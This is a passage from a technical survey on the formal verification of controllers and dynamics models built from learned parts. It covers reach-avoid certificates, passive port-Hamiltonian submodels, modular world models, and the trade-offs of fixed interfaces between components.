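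The 2023 paper adds controllers whose only input is camera-like images of their immediate surroundings, and it reuses trained controllers in new tasks. In one case, before the agent had taken a step in the new environment, the small model correctly predicted that a new combination of trained controllers would meet its requirement.

The weak point is the estimate of p. The theorem requires p to be the lowest probability of success over all entry states, but the method estimates it from simulated runs. If a controller fails only from one corner of a doorway, few runs may start there, and the estimate may be too high. The method is a valid way to combine test results, but the resulting guarantee is no stronger than the tests.

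A certificate can replace the tests. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) trains a controller and a function V that proves a minimum probability of reaching a target while avoiding unsafe states. Suppose V is never negative, is at most 1 at the start and at least 20 in every unsafe state, and falls on average at every step until the system reaches the target. V can then reach 20 in at most one run in 20, because otherwise its average would exceed 1. At least 95% of runs therefore stay safe, and the steady fall in V takes them to the target.

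*Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023) trains a controller and certificate for each sub-task, then combines the sub-tasks' probabilities into a guarantee for the whole task. It tries to certify only the sub-tasks that the whole task needs, and it uses a tighter bound on each sub-task's probability of failure because these probabilities add up along the route. In its experiments, the more complex tasks could not be solved without decomposition. The verifier needs a model of the dynamics to check that V falls on average in every state, while the sampling method does not need one.

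### Learning the dynamics in parts

In the work so far, engineers trained controllers for dynamics that they could write down or simulate. Neary and Topcu (2022), in *Compositional Learning of Dynamical System Models Using Port-Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, train the dynamics model itself in parts. Each submodel has the form

ẋ = (J − R)∇H + Gu.

Here ẋ is the rate of change of the state, H is the energy stored in the component, and ∇H lists how fast that energy changes with each state variable. J moves energy between variables, R removes it through friction, and Gu is the effect of an outside force u. Neural networks can supply H, R and G, while J is known from physics. Training minimises the squared distance between the predicted next state and the recorded one.

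The form guarantees that the model's stored energy never rises faster than outside forces supply it, whatever the networks have learned. This property is called passivity (in this general form, cyclo-passivity). It holds because J is antisymmetric, so it only moves energy between variables, and R is constructed so that it can only remove energy.

To join submodels, an engineer adds their energies, places their R and G terms side by side, and links the submodels with another antisymmetric matrix. In the paper's example, this matrix describes how one spring pulls on the mass next to it. The joined J is still antisymmetric and the joined R still only removes energy, so the whole model is passive too. Passivity is in effect a contract that every component, and any number of components joined this way, satisfies by construction, so it doesn't need to be verified.

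Joining submodels does not preserve accuracy in the same way. Let εᵢ be the largest error in submodel i's rate of change, ηᵢ the largest error in its energy gradient, and σᵢⱼ the strength of the link between i and j. With known links, Neary and Topcu bound the error in the joined model's rate of change by the sum of all the εᵢ plus twice the sum of σᵢⱼηⱼ over linked pairs. The second sum arises because the model calculates a spring's pull on its neighbour from the spring's learned energy. For ten masses in a row, with all εᵢ and ηᵢ equal to 0.01 and links of strength 1, the bound is 0.1 + 0.18 = 0.28, which is 28 times the error of one submodel.

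That is a bound on the rate of change, and a small error in the rate can become a large error in position. A model of a frictionless spring that oscillates 1% too fast can conserve energy perfectly, as the real spring does, but after 50 oscillations it puts the mass at the opposite end of its travel.

A safety limit based on energy has the same weakness. Suppose a mass has 2 joules of energy and the model has learned a spring stiffness of 4 newtons per metre. Passivity then limits the mass to 1 metre from its rest position. If the true stiffness is 1 newton per metre, the real mass can move 2 metres.

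In simulation, Neary and Topcu trained two submodels, each of a mass on a spring with friction, on 100 recorded runs apiece. The joined model accurately predicted how the linked pair would move without any data from the pair. When they treated the link as unknown, they recovered it by linear regression from four recorded transitions of the pair. They then joined copies into a chain of ten and pushed one end back and forth, and the model reproduced the wave that travelled along the chain.

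The paper does not compare its method with a single model of the pair, on the grounds that such a model could not learn the pair's motion without data from it. That is fair for the case studied, but it leaves open how much less accurate the fixed form would be than a single model if such data were plentiful. The method also needs state variables that somebody has already identified and measured, and components whose energy depends only on their own state. The paper leaves learning from video to future work.

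### Modular world models

Nobody can write down the coupling matrix for a video of a kitchen, so some world models learn the division into parts along with the dynamics. In *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019), Anirudh Goyal and colleagues split the memory of a recurrent network into modules with separate weights. At each step, the modules compete for the current input. The few that win update their memories and may read from the other modules, while the rest stay unchanged. The network trains on an ordinary prediction or task loss. It performed better than a standard network when test sequences differed from the training ones, for example when it had to remember symbols over a longer gap.

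*Compete and Compose* (2024) trains a set of mechanisms on several environments with different dynamics. In the first phase, training updates only the mechanism that predicts best, so the mechanisms specialise. In the second, the model learns which mechanisms to apply in a new environment. This adaptation needed less data than ordinary fine-tuning. BRICKS-WM, the 2026 model with separate agent and background modules, belongs to the same family of methods.

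Better generalisation of this kind is measured as an average over the tested environments, but a contract has to cover every input that its assumption allows. Specialised modules alone do not provide that coverage. Even if one mechanism predicts free motion perfectly and another predicts bounces perfectly, a model that picks the free-motion mechanism when a ball reaches a wall will predict that the ball passes through. The part that chooses between mechanisms therefore needs its own contract, or the proof has to allow for its mistakes, as the proof for the racing car did.

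Competition also makes the parent sets larger than they appear. Whether a module updates depends on how its score compares with every other module's, so its next state formally depends on all their states, even if it reads from none of them. If two scores are nearly equal, a tiny change in the input can switch the winner and make the prediction jump. A gain contract has to include the size of that jump in its constant term, and in a feedback loop the jump can recur at every step.

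### Bounds on the error of a learned abstraction

If a modular model has no guarantee, an engineer can try to bound how far it differs from the real environment. Delgrange treats the simplified state of a world model as a contract with that environment, under which states that the model merges should behave alike. Researchers measure this with bisimulation metrics, which put two states close together if they give similar rewards and lead to similar next states. A verifier can then prove a property of the small model and widen the result by the measured error.

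According to Delgrange, current estimates of this error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the agent has already explored every state. Neither is true while the agent is learning. He proposes updating the estimate continually and using it to decide how far ahead the agent may plan. Because errors add up over time, a model that is wrong by at most 0.001 per step can predict the probability of a collision to within 0.05 for 50 steps. If the agent enters a part of the warehouse where the error is 0.005, the predictions stay that accurate for only 10 steps, so the agent should plan less far ahead or collect more data.

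Delgrange would treat changes to the controller in a similar way, with a method called safe policy improvement. The agent keeps all the models consistent with its data and accepts a new controller only if it improves on the current one under every model. This works when the data are fixed and the states are few enough to list. He reports theory that extends the method to deep networks, but no practical algorithm yet that uses the world model to choose actions.

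### What fixed interfaces cost

An interface saves work by leaving out information, some of which may be useful. Suppose a car's camera images show whether the road is wet, but the perception network passes on only the distance to the obstacle. The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s² on a dry road and 4 m/s² on a wet one, so from 20 m/s it needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road and 50 on a wet one. A controller that receives only the distance has to allow 50 metres in all conditions. A network trained end to end, from camera images to braking commands, could learn to allow 25 metres when the road is dry.

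Kazemi and colleagues state the general rule that the best controllers that observe everything do at least as well as the best that observe labels, which do at least as well as the best that observe nothing of their neighbours. The rule does not give the size of the gaps.

The racing car probably lost some performance in this way, because its controllers had to bring it back to a small shared region after each turn. A driver who knows the next corner would often take a shorter line. Ivanov and colleagues do not report the effect on lap times.

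Few measured comparisons exist, and most favour training in parts. The single racing controllers never finished a lap, so we can't tell from them how fast an undivided controller could go. In three of four cases in the 2023 study of learned stability certificates, training in parts earned higher rewards than training the whole system. Kazemi and colleagues compare their method with independent Q-learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings, but not with a central controller that sees the full state. These results show that joint training is hard, but not how much performance is lost by imposing an interface when joint training succeeds. Measuring that loss would require training both versions to convergence on a task small enough for either.

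When a component cannot meet its contract, the usual solution is to relax the contract. The labyrinth method lowers a requirement that a controller cannot meet and raises the others. Ivanov and colleagues go further and compute the final pre- and post-regions after training. They simulate the trained controllers from many starting points, record which starts lead to a crash and where the other runs end, and look for the smallest boxes consistent with these examples. This fits the contracts to what the controllers do, and the verifier makes the final check. They still had to repeat the whole procedure three or four times with different rewards before a controller passed.

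If an interface omits a variable that a component needs, relaxing a number in the contract cannot supply it. For example, changing the braking distance does not help a controller that does not know whether the road is wet. The engineers have to add the missing variable to the interface, a single bit here, and then recheck every component that sends or receives it.

The interface between sub-tasks can also carry more than a single probability p, which doesn't record where or when a sub-task ends. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) summarizes each controller by the probability of each final state and finishing time, with successes kept separate from violated constraints. These summaries can be chained much like the matrices for TaxiNet's lighting scenarios, so a planner can detect that a controller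 usually leaves the agent on the wrong side of the next doorway. The calculation requires a known transition model, and the summary needs an entry for every combination of starting state, final state and finishing time. The labyrinth method stores one number per controller, while this summary stores up to 100 million for a problem with 1,000 states and 100 time steps.
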